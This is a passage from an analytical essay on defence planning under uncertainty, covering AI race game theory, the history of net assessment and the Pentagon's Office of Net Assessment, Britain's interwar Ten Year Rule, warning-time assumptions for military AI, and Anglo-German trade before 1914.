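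*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a different conclusion by assuming, in effect, that d is zero. In its model, the first country to deploy the technology dominates completely, and waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe because the rival will go ahead anyway. The harm a catastrophe would do therefore has no effect on the decision to deploy. It does affect the decision to strike in a nuclear standoff, where a country can avoid the catastrophe by waiting. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success who would lose 90 by failing needs a prize worth more than 10 to justify striking. If the attacker would lose 900, the prize must be worth more than 100.

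Both of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether a small lead would be decisive. A country might have to be many generations of models ahead, and its rival could catch up by stealing or distilling the leader's models, or slow the leader down by sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses and is not a specific weapon, though they accept that it could include a race in military applications. A decisive lead remains possible because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum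 acknowledge, a small lead could become a large one if AI systems begin to improve their successors rapidly.

The assumption that the rival will race whatever happens matters even more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. In the version supporters of racing have in mind, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is better whatever the other country does. The two philosophers lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because the lead may not be decisive.

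Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of these payoffs to matter. Even after the changes, racing is no worse than restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so restraint is the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race. For example, if the rival has a 20 percent chance of racing when the other country holds back, then on these payoffs holding back is better if racing would raise that chance above 30 percent. They think restraint would make a rival substantially less likely to race, but they do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

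Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. But public behavior is weak evidence about a secret program. Fear of a decisive lead could also be dangerous even if no such lead is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a foreign government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such a lead. By citing a national policy of "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" in its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) may therefore increase the danger whether or not dominance is achievable.

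Aschenbrenner has argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to solve safety problems. If so, d might be negative. But the country would have to be willing to give up part of its lead, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Under the condition p > d, accepting that risk would make sense only if racing had an even greater chance of preventing a rival's domination.

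The answer also depends on what a government does to prepare. It can protect its models from theft, strengthen its networks and make its missile submarines harder to find. These measures reduce the harm a stronger rival could do and give that rival little reason to fear an attack, so they can be worthwhile even when p is low. A crash program for AI dominance needs much better evidence because it is more likely to provoke a race.

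## Comparing both sides through net assessment

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends. A government that plans for 70 enemy submarines still does not know whether it would win, because that number leaves out its own forces, its allies and the waters where the two navies would fight. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, compares the "net" to net profit: the assessor sets the rival's forces and plans against those of the assessor's own side, much as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, calls the method comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking. Practitioners use "diagnostic" to mean that the assessor identifies problems and opportunities but usually leaves the choice of strategy to the policymaker.

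Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, proposed the approach in a classified paper of April 1972, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). He argued that the United States was in a prolonged arms race and, to compete better, should work out what the competition was about and settle its own aims. He later told the business scholar Richard Rumelt that the Pentagon had justified its spending as an answer to Soviet spending, in a passage that Bookmate reproduces. Its plans therefore followed Soviet strengths and neglected Soviet weaknesses. Worst-case planners are prone to the same mistake because they imagine a rival at its strongest, with few weaknesses to exploit.

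### The method in order

The assessor begins by defining the competition. In the submarine example, the government may care less about submarines than about keeping its merchant ships safe. The rival's submarines would then matter only if they could reach the shipping lanes. Bracken cites General Motors as a company that misidentified its competition. In the 1970s it thought it was competing with Ford and Chrysler, and it lost customers to Toyota and Nissan. Sometimes nobody has asked the relevant question. Bracken was present when the strategist Herman Kahn told Pentagon officials that his institute had the world's leading experts on ending a nuclear war. Two junior employees had worked on the problem for a couple of days, which Kahn said was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

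Next, the assessor compares trends over decades. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 by 2006. The average increase was about 40 a year, which an analyst could easily dismiss in any one year. Opinion often lags behind such changes. The journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941 and reported that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, but Japan proved him wrong within months.

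The assessor then studies how the rival's organizations behave. Bracken writes that Soviet weapons design bureaus with political influence or famous designers received more than their share of the money. An analyst who looked for a strategic purpose behind every Soviet weapon would therefore have found a plan that didn't exist. The Soviet ground forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, had little interest in striking other continents. This helps explain why Moscow built so many of the shorter-range missiles that American analysts underestimated. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues more broadly that models built on American logic could not reliably predict Soviet choices.

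The assessor uses these findings to look for lasting asymmetries, which are differences between the two sides that neither can soon remove. For example, if a rival's submarines must pass through one shallow strait to reach the open sea, they will still have to do so however many submarines it builds.

The last task is to identify where to compete. The government might put mines and sensors in the strait and order 60 frigates instead of 140. The rival would then gain much less by building more submarines. A planner who counted only the submarines would have no reason to think of the strait.

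Net assessors mostly use scenarios, war games, trend data and judgment. Bracken distrusts large mathematical models because they tend to hide how uncertain the relationships between their variables are. He prefers calculations like the "impromptu two-hour study" of British fighter losses in 1940, which he credits with persuading London not to send more forces to France.

### Bombers and Soviet air defense

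The best-known application of Marshall's ideas concerns American bombers. He and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, had studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on defending their airspace. The Soviet Union also had a separate air defense service, with high standing and its own claim on the budget.

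Marshall's followers saw these defenses as a reason to keep a modern bomber force, whereas a worst-case planner would see them as a reason to give up on bombers, since many might not get through. They argued that as long as the United States had such a force, the Soviet Union would go on buying radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles to protect its enormous territory. It could not spend the same money on missiles aimed at American cities, and the interceptors could not attack the United States. This is a competitive strategy, a plan that uses one side's lasting strengths to draw the other into responses that are costly, or at least less dangerous. Supporters of the B-1 bomber, which Carter canceled in 1977 and Reagan revived in 1981, used this argument. In 1986 Weinberger made competitive strategies an official Pentagon initiative, although he also insisted on worst-case analysis.

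The size of the Soviet effort is well documented. By the early 1980s American officials counted roughly 2,500 interceptors and 10,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, while the United States had dismantled most of its own air defenses. It is much less certain that American bombers caused the spending, or that the spending helped to ruin the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union began ringing Moscow with anti-aircraft missiles in the 1950s, long before Marshall wrote his paper, and the United States had built its bombers to fight a nuclear war. The American bomber force then shrank from well over 1,000 aircraft around 1960 to a few hundred by the late 1970s, yet the Soviets kept their vast air defenses and continued to modernize them. That fits Marshall's view of Soviet habits, but it weakens the claim that more bombers would have led the Soviets to spend much more.

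The strategy's success depends on what the rival would have spent anyway. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion a year on bombers and the Soviet Union spends the equivalent of $15 billion on air defense. If Moscow would have spent $12 billion without the bombers, the bombers impose a cost of only $3 billion. In an economy half the size, that is as heavy a burden as $6 billion would be for the United States, so the bombers must be worth at least another $4 billion for deterrence or some other purpose. If Moscow would otherwise have spent $5 billion, the imposed cost is $10 billion, which is comparable to $20 billion for the United States and justifies the bombers by itself. No Soviet budget records what Moscow would have spent without the bombers, so later writers who credit the bombers with large savings or with the Soviet collapse are guessing.

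### Secrecy, testing and exaggeration

Marshall's 1972 paper remained classified until 2010. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025), wrote that some of the later studies by Marshall's Pentagon office went to only one or two readers. Specialists cannot correct errors in a study they never see. But secrecy also lets analysts describe their own side's weaknesses frankly, and direct access to senior leaders prevents other departments from softening the findings.

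It is also hard to tell whether the method works. The New York Times notes that the office often took on high-risk research that others avoided, so its work sometimes had no tangible or immediate results. Researchers did not agree on a theory to test, either. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) describes two schools of thought about how such competitions develop, one drawing on business planning and the other on economics.

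Supporters reply that the office was right about China. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), its analysts concluded in the 1990s that Beijing meant to build the forces needed to overturn the American-led order, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative partner. One correct forecast is weak evidence without a list of the incorrect ones. But the office was cheap, with about a dozen staff and an annual research budget of roughly $20 million. It would have repaid its costs if once in ten years it had persuaded the Pentagon not to buy $200 million of unneeded equipment.

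Critics also accuse the method of inflating threats. An office whose job is to look for distant dangers is likely to find them, and the judgment about China in the 1990s concerned its intentions as much as its forces. Team B had likewise claimed to understand how Soviet leaders thought, and its estimates were too high.

According to Bracken's history of net assessment, RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that the engines of Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were unreliable. Few of the aircraft could have reached the United States, but only a handful of intelligence officials knew this, and security rules kept them from telling RAND. An assessor with access to both intelligence and American war plans would have given a lower estimate. Bracken cites no document for the story, and it predates Marshall's office, so it shows only that the method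 can lower an estimate.

Marshall's work on the Soviet economy is a better reply. He argued that the CIA understated the burden of military spending, and Garthoff later agreed that the agency's figures were too low. A heavier burden made the Soviet Union look more militarized but also less able to keep up the competition. The second conclusion would have done little to help someone who wanted only to frighten Congress.

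### The Pentagon's office, 1973 to 2026

The Office of Net Assessment opened in 1973, after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed that the Pentagon needed independent comparisons of American and Soviet strength. Andrew Marshall directed it from November 1973 until January 2015. CNAS reports that he told his staff they were there "to inform, not to please". James Baker succeeded him.

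On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025), reassigned the staff and canceled the research contracts. Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office around the department's priorities. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, argued that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. It also described the motive as partly political. The day after the memo, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", President Trump's name for the claim that his 2016 campaign had worked with Moscow.

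Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites a Washington Post report headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The office's current status is unclear. In June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the director's post among its former positions, with Baker as the last holder, and the post remained on that list in August. Both accounts could be true if a smaller office now works under a less senior official, in which case it has probably lost the direct access to the secretary that made it unusual.

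Other officials have taken over some of the comparison. In January 2026 Hegseth made Emil Michael the department's only chief technology officer and told him to advise on whether the United States was gaining an advantage in the global technology competition, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports. Michael also oversees many of the programs meant to create that advantage, so he would partly be judging his own performance.

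That autumn Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the future of war. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. According to a Politico story carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti, Hegseth said they would identify the areas the United States must dominate. Marshall would have first asked which areas were worth dominating. Musk and Luckey run companies that sell to the Pentagon.

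### A sketch for military AI

*Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the tools of net assessment for technology competitions whose outcome could threaten human survival. This sketch is narrower and compares how well American and Chinese forces could use AI in a war over Taiwan during the next ten years. An assessor of the race to build artificial general intelligence would give chips more weight and drones much less.

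| Factor | United States | China | How long the difference may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Ahead, with some of the best models withheld from the public | Close behind, with strong open-weight models | Months |
| Chips | Far more compute, but dependent on factories in Taiwan | Short of advanced chips and reliant on foreign data centers | Years |
| Electricity | New supply is slow to build | Generates more than twice as much and is expanding faster | A decade or more |
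| Data | Long record of combat operations | PLA lacks varied military data, including pictures of foreign equipment | Years |
| Adoption speed | Quick to give staff commercial AI, slow to field drones | Many small, short projects with unknown results | Unknown |
| Trust in subordinates | Doctrine encourages junior commanders to decide | Leaders distrust their officers and want AI to support command | Decades |
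| Exposure to failure | Early and wide use of imperfect models, and reliance on long-distance links | Concept of war that depends on secure networks | Years |

The last column matters most because Marshall looked for differences that would last for decades. A lead in models may disappear before the Pentagon can field a weapon designed to exploit it, since programs take more than 12 years on average. Planners can therefore rely far more safely on differences in command habits and electricity than on this year's benchmark scores.

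Adoption is the hardest factor to judge. *Pete Hegseth creates new 'drone czar' role to manage Pentagon's unmanned systems* (Hindustan Times) describes a July 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field its own at scale. He was arguing for a reorganization, and "adversaries" includes more countries than China. He has since proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to start by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it.

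An assessor should give these American plans no more credit than they would give a Chinese tender. The American side may also become harder for outsiders to assess. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes experts who want the office to publish as much as its predecessor did.

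### Where the plans differ

A planner who assumes the worst about Chinese AI assumes that the PLA can use every Chinese model and chip, that all its procurement projects succeed, and that the software works perfectly in battle. The obvious response is to spend money on building more of everything and fielding it faster. A planner using net assessment would spend some of that money on exploiting the places where Chinese systems are likely to fail.

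Target recognition is one of the PLA's weaknesses, given its shortage of realistic data. Suppose China can send 1,000 drones against 100 American missile launchers. A worst-case planner assumes that every drone will find a launcher and buys 1,000 interceptors at $100,000 each, for $100 million. Another planner buys three decoys for each launcher at $20,000 apiece. If the drones cannot distinguish decoys from launchers, only about 250 will head for real launchers, so this planner buys 250 interceptors. Together with the 300 decoys, they cost $31 million.

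These prices are invented. The cheaper plan is risky because if Chinese engineers obtain pictures of the decoys and retrain the software, all 1,000 drones may find real launchers, leaving the defenders 750 interceptors short. Software can improve much faster than the Soviet Union could replace its interceptors, so the Pentagon would have to change the decoys often and keep some interceptors in reserve. Even with enough interceptors for 625 drones, the plan would cost only $68.5 million. Net assessment gives the planner another option, but someone must still choose the planning case.

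Differences in command habits are a reason to spend some of the money on exercises in which AI software stops working or gives bad advice. If the PLA uses AI to keep decisions in the hands of senior officers, jamming the links between headquarters and units could do unusual damage. American junior commanders are used to deciding for themselves and might cope better when their own links fail, provided they have practiced without AI. A planner trying to match China's purchases would see such exercises as a delay.

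The bomber case also raises the question of what the rival will buy in response. Soviet interceptors were of little use for attacking the United States. When Washington restricts chip exports, however, Beijing spends more on chip factories, which could eventually supply both its economy and its armed forces. The controls may still be worthwhile because they delay Beijing by years, but its spending on factories is not simply wasted in the way Marshall's followers hoped Soviet spending on air defense would be.

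In some respects, net assessment is more alarming than the worst-case count. A small model that guides a cheap drone needs almost none of the compute that analysts measure in H100-equivalents, so China could be dangerous near Taiwan while remaining far behind in chips. The United States also depends on Taiwanese factories for most of its advanced AI chips, so a war over the island could cut off the supply of chips that gives it its largest advantage. An assessor who looked only at Chinese forces would miss that weakness, and the government might not stockpile chips or build more factories elsewhere before a war.

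## Deciding how soon a major war could come: the Ten Year Rule and later warning-time assumptions

Warning time is the period a government expects between the first signs of a major threat and war. A government cannot estimate it just by comparing two navies. If ministers expect years of warning, they can put off ordering frigates and pay only for the shipyards and trained officers they would need to expand. Britain from 1919 to 1932, the United States after 1991 and Australia until 2020 all had reason to think they would have years of warning.

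### Britain's Ten Year Rule

To save money, the British Cabinet told the armed services in August 1919 to draft their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war in the next ten years and would not need an expeditionary force for that purpose. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, the First World War had raised government debt from around 25 percent of national income to about 135 percent. Interest cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, compared with about £20 million in 1913. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he had to pay interest and pensions and could not cut education, so large savings had to come from armaments. Winston Churchill, then secretary of state for war and air, supported the decision.

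An official report on public spending described the instruction, so it was not secret. Ramsay MacDonald, the first Labour prime minister, told Parliament that the services were also instructed to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924). His government left the instruction in place.

The Treasury concluded that defense should cost £135 million in a "normal year". *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts, 2012) uses budgets and press reports to show that the services spent more than twice that in 1920–21. Spending first fell below £135 million in 1922–23, after a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes recommended deep cuts. But prices had also fallen, and after adjusting for that, the government never quite reached its target.

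The services and the Treasury also disagreed about what the rule meant. The Treasury thought it meant that the services should not prepare for a major war before 1929. In 1923 the navy and the air force argued that it required them to be fully ready for one by 1929. Stanley Baldwin's government agreed with them and approved 52 air squadrons and 30 cruisers. The historian John Ferris, whom Crafts follows, considers this the largest interwar rearmament program before 1936. Baldwin's successor, Ramsay MacDonald, let only part of it begin. In 1925 the Cabinet accepted the Treasury's interpretation.

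Churchill, by then chancellor of the exchequer and in charge of the Treasury, wanted to cut income tax. The head of the navy complained that he had gone "economically mad". In July 1928 Churchill persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's central body for military planning, to change the rule. *The Basis of Service Estimates*, a Cabinet minute, quotes the committee's recommendation to assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The ten years now restarted every day, so the date by which the services had to be ready never came any closer. The Foreign Office or the Chiefs of Staff could challenge the assumption, but it stayed in force until somebody did.

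Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years. Even if the chance of a major war is only 2 percent a year, the chance of ten years' peace is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so assuming ten years' peace will be wrong nearly one time in five.

MacDonald, back in office, wanted to abolish the rule in 1931, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, successfully opposed this. That April the head of the navy reported that the fleet could no longer protect British trade in a war. Japan invaded Manchuria in September and attacked Shanghai in January 1932, and the Chiefs of Staff pressed for an end to the rule. The Cabinet dropped it on March 23, 1932, but warned the services not to treat this as permission to spend "without regard to the very serious financial and economic situation".

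### What Britain spent

Most of the figures below come from Crafts. Where he adjusted only the budget estimate for inflation, the last column shows actual spending with the same adjustment. The 1929–30 figure comes from a table in Hansard (1934) and the 1937–38 figure from Engelsberg Ideas.

| Financial year | Defense spending (£ million) | At 1938 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–21 | 290 | 175 |
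| 1921–22 | 190 | 136 |
| 1922–23 | 111 | 97 |
| 1923–24 | 106 | 97 |
| 1924–25 | 115 | 103 |
| 1925–26 | 119 | 107 |
| 1926–27 | 117 | 106 |
| 1927–28 | 117 | 111 |
| 1928–29 | 114 | 107 |
| 1929–30 | 114 | 108 |
| 1930–31 | 111 | 110 |
| 1931–32 | 107 | 115 |
| 1932–33 | 103 | 114 |
| 1933–34 | 108 | 120 |
| 1934–35 | 114 | 125 |
| 1935–36 | 137 | 150 |
| 1936–37 | 186 | 197 |
| 1937–38 | 262 | 262 |
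| 1938–39 | 383 | 383 |

The steepest cuts came before 1923, when the services were still arguing successfully about what the Ten Year Rule required. From 1928–29 to 1932–33, when the rule's ten-year period restarted every day, defense spending fell by about 9 percent in cash but rose by about 6 percent after adjusting for falling retail prices. Excluding pensions and similar charges that bought no current forces, the adjusted total still rose by about 3 percent. Retail prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of a cruiser, so these small increases may not be real, but spending certainly did not collapse in those years.

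The Washington naval treaty of February 1922 also held spending down. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, including two new British battleships, the signatories agreed to build none for ten years. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the British navy kept requesting more of them throughout the 1920s. The treaty also made the Ten Year Rule less reckless than it sounds, because for much of the time the rule was in force, the strongest naval powers had promised not to build the most important warships.

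### Whether the rule weakened Britain

Robert Boothby, Churchill's parliamentary aide in the 1920s, complained in 1970 that Churchill had disarmed the country as nobody had before. Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the Royal Navy's part in the Second World War, also criticized him severely. Sterling (2015) notes in a review that Christopher Bell's *Churchill and Sea Power* is more favorable to him. Bell argues that Churchill did not originate the Ten Year Rule and cannot be blamed for its effects after he left office in 1929. Ferris had already shown that the rule did little to restrain the services before 1924.

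Much of the evidence suggests that the rule reflected financial limits that would have existed anyway. According to Hansard, a Treasury minister later told Parliament that defense spending had been "fairly constant" from 1922 to 1934. That period starts before the Treasury had won the argument over the rule and ends two years after the Cabinet dropped it. Dropping the rule did not release much money either. In 1934 an official committee asked for £77 million over five years to repair the worst deficiencies, and the Cabinet agreed to £57 million.

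But spending could have stayed steady even if the rule stopped the services from buying more. The program that Baldwin approved in 1923 would have added about £35 million a year from 1926–27, an increase of 30 percent over what Britain spent on defense that year. The Treasury could have opposed it on cost alone, but the rule let officials reject a cruiser without discussing Japan, so the rule probably did some harm of its own, though less than Boothby thought.

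The damage to industry is harder to attribute to the rule. *British Naval Policy* describes how the shortage of warship orders hurt shipbuilders, steelmakers, engineering firms and specialized manufacturers of guns and ammunition. The treaty would have eliminated many of those orders even without the rule. The Geddes committee counted £11 million in savings from battleships that Britain would no longer build.

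Aircraft factories recovered faster. In September 1938 only six of the 26 fighter squadrons defending Britain had the most modern aircraft. A year later 26 of 39 had them, and British factories were producing more military aircraft each month than German ones. Any extra fighters bought in 1928 would have been obsolete biplanes by 1939, while cruisers bought that year would still have been useful. The harm done by waiting therefore depended on how quickly each weapon went out of date and whether the factories survived the wait.

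The Ten Year Rule's forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption of ten years' peace was correct until September 1929 and wrong for the rule's last two and a half years. The International Churchill Society (2012) quotes Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, who cited Churchill's claim that there was not the "slightest chance" of war with Japan in his lifetime as a warning against prediction. Churchill was wrong, but Japan attacked 17 years after he wrote this in 1924, so a ten-year forecast would have been right.

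Britain planned for less than the worst case because it was short of money and because civilian ministers could impose an assumption that the services disliked. Prosperity played little part. The services did not come to think the world safer as trade revived, and when the economy recovered in the mid-1930s, Britain could better afford to rearm and did so.

### The United States after 1991

American planners lost their main rival when the Soviet Union collapsed. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told Congress in 1991, "I'm running out of demons." Over the decade, active-duty forces shrank from about 2 million people to 1.4 million. But the military budget was still about $250 billion in 1997, 77 percent of its 1991 level. A defense industry newsletter had predicted that it would fall to $150 billion by 1996.

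*Dueling with Uncertainty* (Conetta and Knight, 1998) argued that planners had kept the U.S. defense budget high by replacing the Soviet threat with "uncertainty". In 1986 the United States spent two-thirds as much on defense as all its potential enemies together, and by 1995 it was spending 76 percent more than they were. Yet the planners, whom Conetta and Knight called "uncertainty hawks", treated any danger with a nonzero chance of happening as a reason to prepare, a standard that no force could be large enough to meet.

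In its 1997 defense review, the Pentagon used a set of "wild card" scenarios. It considered each one improbable but said there was a better than even chance that at least one would happen. This would be true of ten independent scenarios with a 7 percent chance each, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 52 percent. But on average fewer than one of the ten would occur, so a government that prepared for all of them would waste most of its effort.

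Conetta and Knight also criticized the requirement that American forces be able to win two regional wars at almost the same time. The United States had fought one major regional war every 15 to 20 years since 1945. They estimated that the ability to fight a second at the same time might cost $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over 60 years, for an emergency that might happen once. They thought this worthwhile only if a slow response to the second war would be catastrophic, and they considered North Korea and Iraq too weak to make it so. North Korea had almost 4,000 tanks, but a study that adjusted for quality rated them as equal to about 1,500 American ones.

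The planners answered that nobody could know which threat would matter most. Paul Davis of RAND, who denied that capabilities-based planning meant preparing for the worst, wrote that Americans did not know "who or what" that threat would be. Others pointed out that Nazi Germany had rearmed so quickly that a country relying on rebuilding its forces later might be too late. Conetta and Knight replied that in 1928 Germany's factories already produced half as much as those of France, Britain and Russia combined, and that modern aircraft and combat vehicles took three to five times as long to develop as those of the 1930s. Longer development times give a government more time to notice a new rival, but they also slow its response.

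Later events do not settle the argument. From 2003 American troops fought in Iraq and Afghanistan at once, which makes the two-war requirement look less foolish, although the United States chose to start the war in Iraq. Conetta and Knight had a stronger case on China. They quoted one American specialist who expected it to become a major military power between 2020 and 2050, and another assessment that put it about two decades from being able to hold its own against a modern force. Analysts could foresee a new rival long in advance, at least when its strength would lie in ships and aircraft.

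The American economy grew for most of the 1990s, but the planners still found new reasons for large forces. Politicians made the cuts, when the Soviet threat had gone and the federal deficit was large. Military spending began to rise again at the end of the decade, as the budget moved into surplus. The Pentagon wrote its own planning assumption, so it is not surprising that it was less optimistic than the one Britain's Cabinet had imposed on the services.

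### Australia's ten years

From the 1970s, Australian planners assumed that no country in the region could mount a major attack without about ten years of preparation, and that Australia would see the preparations. Unlike the British rule, which was a forecast that nobody would start a great war, this assumption was based on capability, because neighbors lacked the ships and aircraft to invade, whatever their leaders wanted. Judging rivals by capability can therefore justify small forces as well as large ones.

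A government can assume a long warning time only until a rival builds the forces for a major attack. In its Defence Strategic Update of July 2020, the Australian government abandoned its assumption of ten years' warning of a major conventional attack, citing the growth of military power in the region and the speed at which countries could now use it. The government still thought a major war unlikely, but China already had missiles, submarines and long-range aircraft, so the remaining warning depended on judging its leaders' intentions.

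Australia's economy doesn't explain the change either. The country kept the assumption through nearly three decades of uninterrupted growth and dropped it during a recession, when it also planned to spend A$270 billion on military equipment over ten years. If anything, prosperity in the region shortened the warning time by allowing Australia's neighbors to buy better weapons.

### Warning time for AI

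Warning helps only if a government can recognize the threat, decide what to do and build its defenses before the war starts. Hitler took power in January 1933, about six years and seven months before Britain went to war. The Cabinet did not agree on a rearmament program, costing about £1 billion over five years, until February 1936, so Britain took nearly half that time to recognize the threat and decide what to do.

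A single estimate of warning time in years is misleading for AI, because its military uses depend on steps that take very different amounts of time. A cyber unit can switch to a better open-weight model without giving other countries any warning. An army that wants drones able to choose their own targets needs factories, sensors, communications and trained crews, which take years to put in place and are partly visible from abroad. But once the army has them, engineers can improve the software in weeks.

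Suppose a rival spends five years building 2,000 drones whose software cannot tell launchers from decoys, then fixes the software in three months. The defender needs four years to build enough interceptors. If it starts when it first sees the drone factory, it will be ready 15 months before the drones are fully effective. If it waits until the rival begins fixing the software, it will be ready almost four years too late. Nearly all the warning comes while the drones are being built, when an assessor could still accurately report that they don't work well.

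American reports that Chinese drones had only modest AI in 2024 are less reassuring than they seem, because AI is the part of the weapon that can change fastest. Anyone assessing warning time should give more weight to how many drones the PLA has, whether its units train with them and whether their communications work.

A government that expects no war for several years could still use the time sensibly by delaying large purchases of AI models. They are more like the biplanes of 1928 than the cruisers, since a model bought today will soon be obsolete. Meanwhile, the government could pay for electricity supplies, secure networks, test ranges, military data and experienced operators, which stay useful much longer and would let the armed forces adopt better models quickly. The Pentagon's major weapons, however, take more than 12 years on average, so even a correct assumption of ten years' peace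 would not leave enough time to complete one begun after the warning arrived.

The 1928 rule stayed in force until someone objected, an arrangement poorly suited to AI, which changes within months. Assumptions about a rival's AI could instead expire on a schedule, perhaps every six months for cyber operations and every two years for drones, unless officials renewed them based on new evidence. Frequent reviews might cause alarm whenever a Chinese company released a strong model. Officials could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand which purchases or exercises would shorten the assumed warning time, and by how much.

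## Deciding whether trade lowers the threat: Britain and Germany before 1914

A rival that would lose its best customer by going to war has a reason to avoid it, so growing trade might let planners assume less than the worst. Britain and Germany are a hard test because they traded heavily, yet competed at sea for more than a decade before they went to war in August 1914. If trade had this effect in Britain, officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, should have grown less suspicious of Germany as trade expanded, or at least cited trade when they considered how many ships to build.

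### Customers and rivals

In 1913 Britain bought about £80 million of goods from Germany, roughly a tenth of all its imports. It sold Germany about £41 million of British goods and about £20 million of foreign goods that passed through British ports. Britain was Germany's largest customer, taking about a seventh of its exports, and Germany was Britain's second largest, after India.

The two countries' finances were also closely connected. London firms guaranteed bills of exchange, the short-term promises to pay that merchants used while goods were in transit. About £350 million of these bills were outstanding in the summer of 1914, and German traders were among the heaviest users. Three of the largest German banks had branches in London. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured much of the German merchant fleet, and its representatives told a government inquiry before the war that they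 would have to pay German owners for ships the Royal Navy sank.

British exports to Germany rose by more than half between 1904 and 1913. The Royal Navy's budget rose by about 60 percent between 1908–09 and 1914–15, from £32 million to £51 million. These figures do not prove that trade had no effect, since the budget might have risen faster without it. The reasons officials gave for what they built are better evidence.

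### A fleet to protect trade

Trade was one of Germany's official reasons for the naval race. The navy law of 1898 set the fleet at 19 battleships and provided for each ship to be replaced automatically after 25 years. A second law doubled the number to 38 in 1900. According to its preamble, only a strong battle fleet could protect German sea trade and colonies.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed both laws, did not expect to equal the Royal Navy. Under his "risk theory", Germany needed only enough ships to make a British victory ruinous. Suppose Britain had 40 battleships and lost 20 of them destroying a German fleet of 25. If France and Russia had 25 between them, they would then outnumber Britain, which would no longer command the sea. A British government that foresaw this would avoid fighting Germany and might make concessions to it. But the theory depended on Britain having other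 enemies, and Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose ten heavy guns and turbine engines made all earlier battleships second-rate. Britain's large lead in older ships counted for less, and Germany could compete in the new type from a nearly equal start. Hansard (1909) records that from 1905–06 to 1909–10 Germany provided for 17 battleships and armored cruisers and Britain for 16, but the British figure was about to rise sharply.

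### The scare of 1909

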